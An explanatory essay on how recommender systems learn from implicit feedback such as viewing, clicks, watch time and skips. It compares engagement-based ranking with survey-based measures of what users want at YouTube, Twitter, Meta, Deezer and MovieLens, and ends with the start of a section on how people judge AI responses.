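Suppose the system predicts 0.6 for three programmes.

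| Viewing | r | p | c | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched three times | 3 | 1 | 121 | 121 × 0.4² = 19.4 |
| Watched 70% once | 0.7 | 1 | 29 | 29 × 0.4² = 4.6 |
| Never watched | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.6² = 0.36 |

Training will raise the first prediction strongly and lower the last one only weakly. The unwatched programmes still matter, because the average box had tuned in to only about 107 of 17,000. A system trained only on watched programmes would have nothing but ones in its data, and would fail in the same way as one trained only on five-star ratings.

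The researchers tested the method on the following week's viewing, leaving out programmes the same box had already shown. For each programme people watched, they measured its position in the recommended list, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. With a random list, the average position would be 50%.

| Method | Average position in the list |
|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first | 16.5% |
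| Amount watched, treated as a rating | 13.4% |
| Preference, with equal confidence in every case | 10.5% |
| Preference and confidence | 8.6% |

This is good evidence for separating preference from confidence, but weaker evidence that each extra viewing should count for more. Some boxes had recorded the same programme hundreds of times, so the experiment used a logarithmic version of the formula, c = 1 + α log(1 + r/ε), with ε set to 0.00000001. Because ε is so small, 300 viewings add only about 1.3 times as much confidence as one full viewing, and watching 1% of a programme adds three-quarters as much as one full viewing. Most of the improvement probably came from trusting "watched" far more than "not watched".

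### Position on the page

People can click only what they notice, and they notice what is near the top of a list. Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of students using Google to answer ten questions (*Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, 2007). The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That could be because Google had put the better result first.

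In a second round, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. Independent judges decided which of the two summaries looked more relevant. The table counts the searches in which a student clicked only one of the two results.

| Order shown | Judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First result | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second result | 5 | 2 |
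| Swapped | First result | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second result | 10 | 7 |

When the second result was better, students still chose the first in 15 of 24 cases. The numbers are small, but the effect was statistically significant under both orders. Joachims and colleagues suspected that students trusted Google to put the best result on top.

A third group saw Google's results in reverse order, and the results they clicked were on average less relevant. So a click seems to mean that a result looked better than the others the person considered, but not necessarily that it was good.

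Joachims and colleagues therefore proposed using clicks only as comparisons. If someone clicks the third result and skips the second, the third counts as better. Clicks on results 1, 3 and 5 give three comparisons, in which 3 beats 2, 5 beats 2 and 5 beats 4. In the first round, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, a good result for free data given that the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time.

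The rule assumes that people have read the results they skip. Students who clicked the third result had already looked at the second 83% of the time, but those who clicked the fifth had looked at the first only 55% of the time. A click on the top result produces no comparison, because there is nothing above it to skip. Every comparison the rule does produce favours a lower result over a higher one, so the data can only provide evidence against the current ranking.

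YouTube has used a method that corrects for the effect of a video's position on clicks without discarding any clicks. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a large network that predicts a viewer's response to a video and a small one that estimates how much the video's position helps it on that type of device. During training, the system adds the two outputs and converts the sum into a probability. It leaves position out when it ranks new videos.

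Adding the outputs at that stage multiplies the odds of a click, which are the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click. Suppose viewers click video A 20% of the time in first place and video B 10% of the time in fifth. Their odds are 0.25 and 0.11. If first place triples the odds compared with fifth, A would have odds of 0.083 in fifth place, which is a click rate of 7.7%, compared with B's 10%. B is therefore the more attractive video, even though A gets twice as many clicks.

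In a live trial, this correction raised YouTube's engagement measure by 0.24%. Giving the main network the position as an ordinary input lowered it by 0.07%. Even a small percentage is a lot of viewing on a service of that size, but the trial measured the correction's effect on engagement, so it doesn't show whether people got videos they liked better.

The method can separate position from appeal only if similar videos have appeared in different positions. If the old system always put football first, we can't tell from the logs how football would have done in fifth place. *Revisiting two tower models for unbiased learning to rank* (Bendersky, 2022) points out that such methods also assume that position affects only whether people look at an item. The search experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because students looked at the top two results about equally and still favoured the first.

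Shuffling the list for some users would measure the effect of position more directly, but those users would see worse lists. Ruffini, Bellini and colleagues, who work on Amazon Music, say in *Modeling Position Bias Ranking for Streaming Media Services* that existing methods are hard to use in industry partly because they need special interventions.

### Items the system chose to show

Correcting for position helps only with items that were shown on the page. Zhao and colleagues point out that someone may click a video because the system selected it, even if it was far from the most useful one in the catalogue. The next model learns from that click and selects similar videos again. A documentary that the same viewer would have loved is never shown, so it never enters the log, and more clicks on the selected videos don't reveal the mistake.

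A platform can break the feedback loop by showing some items at random, or by weighting clicks by inverse propensity, provided that every item had some chance of being shown. YouTube's engineers preferred to estimate the bias while training the main model, because behaviour on the site can change significantly from day to day. They acknowledge that this handles only the biases they know about and can describe in the network's inputs.

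Recommendations also get credit in the logs for things people would have done anyway. *Mitigating Targeting Bias in Content Recommendation with Causal Bandits* addresses this problem in online shopping with uplift modelling, which estimates how much a recommendation changes the chance of an action. Suppose a shop can promote either coffee or tea. Promoting coffee raises the share of customers who buy it from 60% to 62%, and promoting tea raises its share from 5% to 12%. A system that promotes the product people are most likely to buy will choose coffee. One that predicts uplift will choose tea, because the promotion adds seven percentage points instead of two.

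The correction depends on knowing what customers do when they don't see the recommendation. The shop has to withhold it from some customers, who must be comparable to those who see it. Otherwise the two groups may behave differently because they contain different kinds of customers.

### Misleading titles

People decide whether to click before they see the page behind the link, so a misleading title can attract clicks. The judges in the first round of the search study also assessed the summaries that Google displayed rather than the pages themselves, so the 80.8% agreement shows that clicks identify results that look promising.

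According to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube recognised in 2011 that a click doesn't show whether a viewer found what they wanted. In its example, a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match opens one video after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about it. A system that counts clicks records each one as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, the number of minutes people spend on a video, and views immediately fell by 20%.

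Views may have fallen because viewers no longer had to open several videos to find the right one. But they would also have fallen if the system had started to favour longer videos, because people can watch fewer of those in the same amount of time. The company says it accepted the drop to give viewers more value, but it doesn't give satisfaction figures from the time that would distinguish these explanations.

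Using watch time to correct for misleading titles assumes that people leave when a video disappoints them. This seems reasonable for the tennis fan, who can tell within seconds whether the title was misleading. It works less well when viewers have to wait until the last minute of a video to find out whether it contains the promised revelation.

### Long videos and televisions left on

Measuring watch time in minutes favours long videos, because they can collect more minutes. *Duration Bias in Video Recommendations* (Dharwadker, 2024) calls this a significant challenge for platforms that rank short and long videos together. If a viewer quits an hour-long lecture after ten minutes and then watches all of a 30-second clip, the lecture gets 20 times as much watch time.

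The simplest correction is to divide viewing time by length, as Hu, Koren and Volinsky did when they measured viewing in units of whole programmes. The lecture then scores 0.17 and the clip 1. This assumes that finishing a clip is as good a sign of interest as finishing a lecture, which is doubtful because a clip may end before the viewer has decided whether to leave. Dividing by length can therefore easily replace a bias towards long videos with one towards short ones.

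A platform could instead compare how long someone watches a video with how long other people watch videos of about the same length. Ten minutes of an hour-long lecture might be more than most people watch. This stops the measure from favouring long or short videos, but it assumes that both are equally good on average. If the long ones on a service are better, the correction hides that difference.

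Time can also accumulate without anybody paying attention. Hu, Koren and Volinsky saw many boxes that stayed on one channel for hours, and reasoned that the viewer had probably chosen the first programme but might have slept through the later ones. They multiplied the viewing of the t-th programme after a channel change by

e^(6 − 2t) / (1 + e^(6 − 2t))

The first programme after a viewer changes channel keeps 98% of its value, the third 50% and the fifth less than 2%. The constants were chosen by experiment, so the formula is a guess about attention that happened to improve predictions. It undervalues the later programmes when someone chose the channel because she liked everything on it. Services that start the next episode automatically have the same problem, because the log alone can't show whether a viewer is watching or asleep.

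### From clicks to several targets at YouTube

Covington, Adams and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe a ranking system built around watch time. It still predicted clicks, but each click counted in proportion to the minutes watched, while each time a video was shown without a click counted once. The odds that such a model learns are

total minutes watched ÷ number of times shown without a click

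As the table shows for two imaginary videos, this is close to the expected watch time, which is the average number of minutes watched each time the video is shown.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 100 | 100 |
| Clicks | 5 | 10 |
| Minutes watched per click | 10 | 2 |
| Odds the model learns | 50 / 95 = 0.53 | 20 / 90 = 0.22 |
| Actual minutes per showing | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Video B gets more clicks, but video A has a higher expected watch time. The learned value is close to the true expected watch time because clicks are rare. If half the people who saw a video clicked it, the learned value would be twice the true one.

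By 2019 YouTube was predicting several user reactions at once. Zhao and colleagues divide them into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. The system multiplied the predictions together, each with a weight that engineers tuned by hand. One very low prediction therefore lowers the whole score sharply, whereas in the weighted sum that X uses, a high prediction can outweigh a low one.

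Predictions can interfere with one another when a single network makes them all, since what helps to predict clicks may not help to predict likes. Zhao and colleagues divided part of the network into small subnetworks and used a different mixture of them for each prediction. With eight subnetworks, engagement rose by 0.45% and satisfaction in user surveys by 3.07%, compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network as large as the new one gained 0.10% and 1.89%, so more than half of the rise in satisfaction came from size alone. All these versions predicted both engagement and satisfaction, so the trial doesn't show what YouTube gained by adding satisfaction to watch time.

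YouTube also asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A model trained on these ratings predicts how everyone else would have answered. The company checks the model against answers held back from training, but those also come only from people who were willing to answer. The usual test of predicted ratings has the same weakness, as the random songs on Yahoo! showed.

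Some reactions mean more from one person than from another. YouTube gives the example of a user who shares every video, including ones they rate one or two stars, and says its system learns to give that person's shares little weight. Other systems adjust for generous and harsh raters in the same way.

By 2026, X and Disney+ were predicting several reactions too. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (Gu, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) reports that reactions on Twitch, a live-streaming service, are sparse and delayed, and that the data are biased for different groups of users. Delay matters because a model trained on yesterday's log treats a reaction that hasn't happened yet as one that never will. If a viewer subscribes to a channel a week after discovering it, the training data may already count the recommendation that led her there as a failure.

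### Repeated listening on Deezer

Hu, Koren and Volinsky assumed that confidence should keep rising with repetition. Music is a good test of this because people often play the same song dozens of times and can grow tired of it. Sguerra and colleagues studied about 11 million plays by 40,600 Deezer users, logged from January 2022 to May 2023. They counted a play of at least 30 seconds as a listen and anything shorter as a skip.

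They grouped plays by how many times the user had already listened to the song and how long ago the last listen was. In each group they estimated the probability that a user would listen instead of skipping. A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. In their first analyses the researchers started every group at Beta(5, 5), as if they had already seen five listens and five skips, and then added the real counts:

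Beta(5 + listens, 5 + skips)

estimated probability of listening = (5 + listens) / (10 + listens + skips)

A group with 80 listens and 20 skips gets an estimate of 0.77, and the range that contains the true value with 95% probability is about 0.16 wide. A group with 8 listens and 2 skips has the same proportion of listens, but its estimate is 0.65 and its range is about 0.40 wide. The estimate measures how consistently people listen in that situation, and the width of the range shows how much data supports the estimate.

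After the first listen, the probability of listening rose until about the tenth and then declined. This fits psychologists' finding that familiarity tends to increase liking up to a point and then produce boredom. People also seldom skipped a song they had only just heard, and the probability of listening peaked again about 24 hours after the last listen, perhaps because they were back on the same commute. According to Sguerra and colleagues, a ninth play a day after the eighth fits a strong, repeatable pattern, while a fortieth play after a very long gap is much harder to interpret.

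The researchers used these estimates to replace the play count in Hu, Koren and Volinsky's confidence formula. One version added up the probabilities for all of a user's plays of a song, and another compressed that total logarithmically. The version closest to the original idea divided each probability by the width of its range plus a constant, so that well-supported estimates counted for more. The researchers then tested whether the system could find two songs new to each user that the user went on to play, using Deezer's data and public logs from the music site Last.fm.

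| | Best standard weighting | Best new weighting | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer: test songs found in the top ten | 2.39% | 2.47% | 3.4% |
| Last.fm: test songs found in the top ten | 3.43% | 3.51% | 2.2% |

A measure that also gives credit for placing the songs higher in the list improved by 4.7% on Deezer and 3.0% on Last.fm. The gains are modest but statistically significant, and they required no new data from users. They are also larger than one might expect, given that the typical user in both datasets had played a given song only once. A single play has no pattern of repetition to analyse, so the improvement had to come from the minority of cases with repeat plays.

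The evidence for weighting by certainty is weaker than the evidence for using patterns of repetition. Dividing by the width of the range gave the best top-ten results on Deezer, but on Last.fm it found only 3.33% of the test songs, fewer than the best standard weighting. The best version on Last.fm was the compressed total, which ignores the width. Last.fm doesn't record how long people listen, so the researchers had to infer skips from the time until the next song, which may have hidden much of the pattern.

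The weights also reflect how listeners behave as a group. Few listeners still play a song all the way through the fiftieth time, so the system gives each of those late plays less weight, even though the song may well be the listener's favourite. A second play also isn't equivalent to a second rating, because hearing the song again can change how much she likes it, and she may skip it only because she is in a hurry.

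### Good predictions of ambiguous behaviour

Logs are very good at predicting more of the same behaviour. In the television study, a programme that people went on to watch was in the top 1% of their recommendations about 27% of the time, even though the test excluded everything they had already seen. Accuracy was much higher when the test included familiar programmes. A reminder that a favourite series is on tonight can be useful, but viewers often least need recommendations for the programmes they are most predictably going to watch.

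Accuracy on past logs doesn't guarantee a better product either. Zhao and colleagues often found that a model's results on YouTube's logs didn't match its results with live users. A live trial partly solves this by measuring what people do when the recommendations change, but it still measures only behaviour. If viewing time rises, people may be enjoying the new recommendations more, or they may just find them harder to turn off.

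Hu, Koren and Volinsky acknowledged that they had measured only how well their system predicted future viewing, whereas a recommender is meant to lead people to things they would otherwise have missed. They found it hard to see how anyone could evaluate that without studying users in depth and questioning them.

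## Experiments and surveys that compare engagement with what users say they want

Questioning users in depth is slow, but several groups have since done it on working platforms. They asked people whether they wanted the posts, films or videos that a system had ranked by predicted behaviour.

### Tweets that people wanted to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 test of Twitter's ranking. The researchers recruited 806 users through a website for paid online tasks. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each person, and hid them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed the person both sets in random order and asked about each tweet,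 including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the answers about chronological tweets.

| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Is the author angry? | +0.47 |
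| Does the tweet make you angry? | +0.27 |
| Does the tweet make you happy? | +0.12 |
| Is the author hostile to your political opponents? (political tweets) | +0.24 |

People barely preferred the ranked tweets. If the answers followed a bell curve, people would prefer a randomly chosen ranked tweet to a chronological one about 52% of the time, but a ranked political tweet only about 45% of the time.

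The ranking has a much larger effect on how much people use Twitter. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review of public evidence and the experience of staff from seven large platforms, cites a study of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. They saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed, which means ranking increased the number of tweets people saw by about 60%. That figure isn't on the same scale as the survey results, and a feed that is slightly better at every step might keep people scrolling for much longer. But a company that saw only the 60% increase would probably overestimate how much more its users liked the tweets.

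*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) also compared the two feeds. It found that the ranked feed contained less news, but the news was less extreme and slightly more reliable. This finding and the earlier one could both be true, since a feed can link to more reliable news and still favour the angriest comments about it.

Milli and colleagues note that their participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas people scrolling through Twitter can ignore the ones that annoy them.

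### One algorithm trained on ratings or on actions

In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) kept the algorithm the same and changed what it learned to predict, whereas the Twitter study compared a ranking algorithm with no ranking. In a 2017 field experiment on MovieLens, they randomly assigned members to one of six recommenders and analysed 1,508 people who had taken part for at least a month.

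One recommender predicted star ratings. Another used the same method to predict whether a member would respond positively to a film on the page. Clicking for details, adding the film to a wishlist or giving it at least four stars counted as positive responses. Giving it 3.5 stars or less or clicking "not interested" counted as negative.

| | Trained on ratings | Trained on actions |
|---|---|---|
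| Front-page views per member | 9.6 | 13.1 |
| Further pages of films viewed per member | 41.8 | 72.6 |
| Front-page views with a positive action | 7.4% | 14.7% |
| Front-page views with a negative action | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| Average satisfaction score | 2.89 | 3.03 |

All the differences except the one in satisfaction were statistically significant. Training on actions doubled the rate of positive actions on the front page but multiplied the rate of negative ones by 2.6. Members also viewed 74% more pages of further films, which may be a bad sign, because those who browsed more pages were less satisfied after accounting for how often they visited and how they reacted. They may still have been looking for something to watch.

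The experiment can't show that satisfaction stayed the same, because only about 60 people per recommender answered each survey question. If their answers typically varied by about a point, the experiment could have missed a real difference of half a point.

The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare explicit with implicit feedback, because about 47% of the positive actions during it were high ratings, which are explicit. The action model also learned from films that members saw and ignored, whereas the rating model learned only from films they had rated. Some of the gain in engagement may have come from that extra information.

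A third recommender combined the two predictions and adjusted their weights as members reacted. It kept the higher number of front-page views and positive actions, but members viewed only 48.4 further pages, which was not reliably more than with ratings alone. Another recommender learned to favour films that had preceded a return visit within a week. It didn't make members return more often, and its average satisfaction score of 2.62 was the lowest of the six, although this difference was not reliable either.

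### From a few survey answers to every video

Platforms can't question everyone about everything, so they use a small survey to train a model that predicts the other answers.

1. The platform picks viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the person has just seen.
2. Engineers give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond.
3. They train a model to predict the answers from data the platform has for every user and video, such as the predicted probability of a like.
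4. The model estimates how each user would answer about each candidate video, and the ranking formula includes this estimate as another term.

The random choice in the first step is the main advantage over buttons, because buttons collect opinions only from people who decide to press them. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used surveys about individual items. YouTube predicts answers to its satisfaction survey in this way. According to Meta's *Friend Bubbles* (2026), the company also asks randomly selected Facebook users whether they feel close to a particular friend, and trains a model on the answers.

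The most detailed recent figures come from Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026). Reels is Facebook's feed of short videos. Meta asked people how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converted the answers to yes or no. It compared a model trained on these answers with the rules of thumb it had previously used to identify people's interests.

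| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos labelled correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These three measures together reveal how common real matches were. Let m be the share of videos that matched. The earlier rules missed 54.6% of the matches. For each real match they found, they also made 0.517 / 0.483 ≈ 1.07 false ones, so the false matches came to 0.454 × 1.07 ≈ 0.486 of m. Since they were wrong about 40.5% of all videos,

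0.546m + 0.486m = 0.405

which gives m ≈ 0.39. The figures for the new model give the same answer. Videos picked at random would therefore have matched 39% of the time, not far below the 48.3% that the earlier rules achieved. Labelling every video a mismatch would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were.

Likes and viewing time may still be useful evidence of interest despite this result. Meta doesn't explain how the earlier rules worked, and the new model's inputs include the main system's existing predictions of what users will do. Some of the improvement probably came from using the survey to learn which behaviours reflect interest and how much weight to give each.

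In Meta's live test with over ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The system was trained to predict answers to the survey question, so the survey results should improve, and the rise in engagement is more surprising. Meta evidently had room to improve both at once. Meta doesn't say how long the test ran.

Poor predictions of individual answers can still be useful. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only 4% of the variation. But a ranking system chooses from many candidates. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the real answers for the tenth of videos with the highest predictions will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the average for the whole pool, which is a worthwhile gain.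 Part of the remaining error is noise in the answers themselves, which no model could predict.

### Who answers, and what the question asks

Even when users are randomly selected for a survey, they choose whether to answer it. If daily users answer more often than occasional ones and also like the videos more, the raw results overstate how much users like the videos overall. Inverse propensity weighting can correct for this, as it does for missing ratings, by weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate.

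Weighting survey answers to correct for nonresponse works only if the people who answer resemble those in their group who don't. If annoyed users close the survey and contented ones fill it in, the weighted result is still too favourable. A survey in the feed also doesn't reach people who have left the platform. Meta weights its survey responses for nonresponse but still lists bias in how it samples and delivers surveys as a problem to work on.

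Correcting for these biases can help a platform avoid showing people things they object to. *USM* (2024) describes a model that predicts survey answers after adjusting for bias. When the researchers launched it on their platform, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Staff at several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it doesn't separate good posts from very good ones. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". People also give different answers when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world, so a platform has to decide which answer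 it wants to predict.

### How use can rise while welfare falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how more engagement could make people worse off even if the platform cares only about their happiness. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

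In their model, a user looks at one item after another. The user has an impulsive side, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective side, which thinks ahead. Welfare means what the reflective side gets out of the visit. The model needs four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could do elsewhere in the same time.
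- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the probability, after each item, that the impulsive side carries on regardless. The researchers call this "moreishness".

The reflective side stays interested for 1 / (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, the user would like to leave, but the impulsive side continues for another p / (1 − p) items on average. Each of these is worth nothing to the reflective side and costs W in lost time. Therefore

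expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The reflective side can predict this and doesn't open the app if the expected welfare is negative. For example, suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform's content becomes steadily more moreish.

| p | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
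| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.5, sessions become 20% longer and the user's welfare falls by 40%. At 0.75, a session would last eight items and leave the user worse off by 0.5, so the user quits altogether. The platform sees engagement rise with p until that point.

More engagement doesn't always reduce welfare in this model. The table shows three changes to the original content, each of which lengthens the session from five items to six.

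| Change | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| More moreish (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.833) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish and more valuable (p = 0.5, v = 1.9) | 6 | 3.5 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between these cases. The last row also shows that appealing to impulse isn't always harmful, since a gripping series may be both better and harder to turn off.

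The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the reflective side's wishes are what the person really wants, but someone who planned to read for an hour and laughed at videos instead may not regret it. The model may also overestimate how readily people quit, because it assumes that they foresee how long they will stay. Someone who underestimates their time on an app every evening could keep returning to it even though it makes them worse off.

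### Short tests and long ones

In the model, all users with the same tastes quit at the same moment. Real people differ in how they value their time, so some would leave long before others, and a platform could notice these early departures if it waited. But Cunningham and colleagues say that companies usually test a ranking change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it.

In two cases, a test's effect on engagement reversed when it ran for longer. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks, viewing time was down 0.5%, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality posts, including clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other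 users.

Cases like these support the view that engagement and satisfaction agree over a long enough period. Several platforms also told the reviewers that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with long-term use, but the reviewers knew of no clear public evidence for this. Long-term use is an imperfect measure too, because people can return out of habit.

Engagement and what users say they want seem to conflict mainly on certain subjects. Workshop participants reported that the most engaging posts were especially likely to be low quality when they concerned politics or health. In 2021, Facebook stopped using the likelihood of comments and shares to promote political posts. This fits the Twitter experiment, in which people liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but liked the political ones less.

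Platforms may be able to reduce toxic content without making users enjoy them much less. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less space to extreme users and toxic posts. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people continued to enjoy the platform.

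### Whether "not interested" buttons work

Most platforms have buttons that let users say what they don't want. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with 22,722 volunteers. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of four messages, depending on the volunteer's randomly assigned group, or no message if the volunteer was in a control group.

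For Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, researchers paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged about 40,000 of these pairs, and the researchers counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. The study reports the share of bad recommendations that each feedback message prevented, compared with sending nothing.

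| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Only about 23 in 1,000 pairs in the control group were bad recommendations. If the percentages in the table held for every pair, "not interested" would lower that to about 20, and "don't recommend channel" to about 13. These are rough estimates, because the percentages come from pairs the researchers considered high-risk.

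YouTube objected to how Mozilla had defined success. In the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, spokeswoman Elena Hernandez says the controls don't remove whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable defence of the dislike button, since someone who dislikes one horror video may still enjoy others. It is less convincing for "don't recommend channel", which is meant to block a specific channel. Using it only reduced the rejected channel's share of recommendations from about 0.4% to 0.1%. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because volunteers went back to the channel themselves, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

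Tubefilter (2022) points out that the volunteers chose to install the extension and that Mozilla competes with YouTube's owner, Google. Random assignment still makes the comparison between buttons fair, but the effects might differ for other users.

An experiment with simulated users found a much stronger effect. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, programmed accounts to watch 40 videos on one political or religious topic and then try different ways of removing that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

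The simulated users pressed the "Not interested" button whenever the topic appeared on the homepage and did nothing to suggest an interest in it. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube normally and may have kept watching videos like the ones they rejected. The button can evidently work for people who use it persistently and consistently, but few do. In a survey of 300 American adults by Liu and colleagues, 44% didn't know the button existed.

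TikTok's "Not Interested" button has a similar weakness. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, created accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then copied each account's history to several new ones so they could test different behaviour from the same starting point. Some copies skipped every video on the topic, while others watched each one and then pressed the button. Both methods reduced the number of such videos, and the button usually worked better, even though those accounts had watched the videos first.

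When accounts stopped signalling disinterest in a topic and watched it again, the topic often took over their feeds, though less often for betting than for cooking or fitness. The researchers call this a relapse. It helps someone who has started cooking again, but for someone trying to give up gambling, one evening of watching could undo 200 videos' worth of effort, because TikTok's system treats the latest behaviour as a change in what the user wants.

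Results from simulated accounts may not last. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier experiments and found that the results had changed considerably within three years, and that small differences in how the accounts behaved could also change them.

Negative buttons can help a platform more than their direct effects suggest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it trained a model to predict dislikes and used the predictions in everyone's ranking, "worth your time" survey scores rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory posts fell by 8% to 10%. Buttons that are easier to use also collect more feedback. When Mozilla excluded the heaviest users of feedback buttons, volunteers with its one-click button gave feedback 50 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 23 times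 for those who had only YouTube's own controls.

*MovieExplorer* (2018) reports that, in a field test with 1,950 users, people were less satisfied with a film-browsing tool when its buttons did nothing.

### Stated preferences have biases too

Survey answers can also misrepresent what people want. Answering doesn't commit people to watching anything, so they can describe the viewer they would like to be, as Netflix's members did when they gave documentaries five stars but watched comedies. According to Zhao and colleagues, Netflix engineers warned in 2012 that ranking by predicted ratings can leave out films that people want to watch but wouldn't rate highly.

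Users' considered preferences can also favour their own political side. Milli and colleagues used their survey to build a third feed for each person, made up of the ten tweets out of roughly twenty that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, but almost all the reduction in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

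When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, the selected tweets were much less hostile towards opponents, and people weren't shown more content from their own side. The study can't show what a platform could achieve with its whole supply of tweets, because the researchers had only about twenty to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. People might welcome their opponents' tweets if more of them were polite.

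Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a platform can try different wordings of its survey questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial change. Former employees have claimed that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

An honest answer to a good question may still miss what matters to the person. Someone trying to stop gambling could truthfully tell Meta that a betting video matches their interests perfectly. Someone else might rate each of 60 videos highly and still regret the three hours spent watching them.

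Surveys about whole visits or general wellbeing come closer to measuring that regret, but changes to ranking rarely shift the answers much. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the effects on broad measures such as wellbeing are usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 people in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 157,000. Most platforms therefore can't use wellbeing to judge a routine change, even if many small changes would eventually add up.

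## Experiments on how people judge AI responses

A company that trains an AI assistant usually pays people to judge its responses. The company chooses which responses each judge sees and expects a verdict on nearly all of them, so the results have fewer gaps than the ratings on a film site. The drawback is that the judge often didn't ask the question and doesn't need the answer.

### What cancels in a choice between two responses

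Judges may score one response, for example from 1 to 7, give it a thumbs up or down, or choose the better of two. Some companies also ask how much better it is. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of a personal offset, which is positive for generous judges and negative for strict ones, and the quality of the response:

score of A = offset + quality of A

score of B = offset + quality of B

Subtracting one from the other gives

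score of A − score of B = quality of A − quality of B

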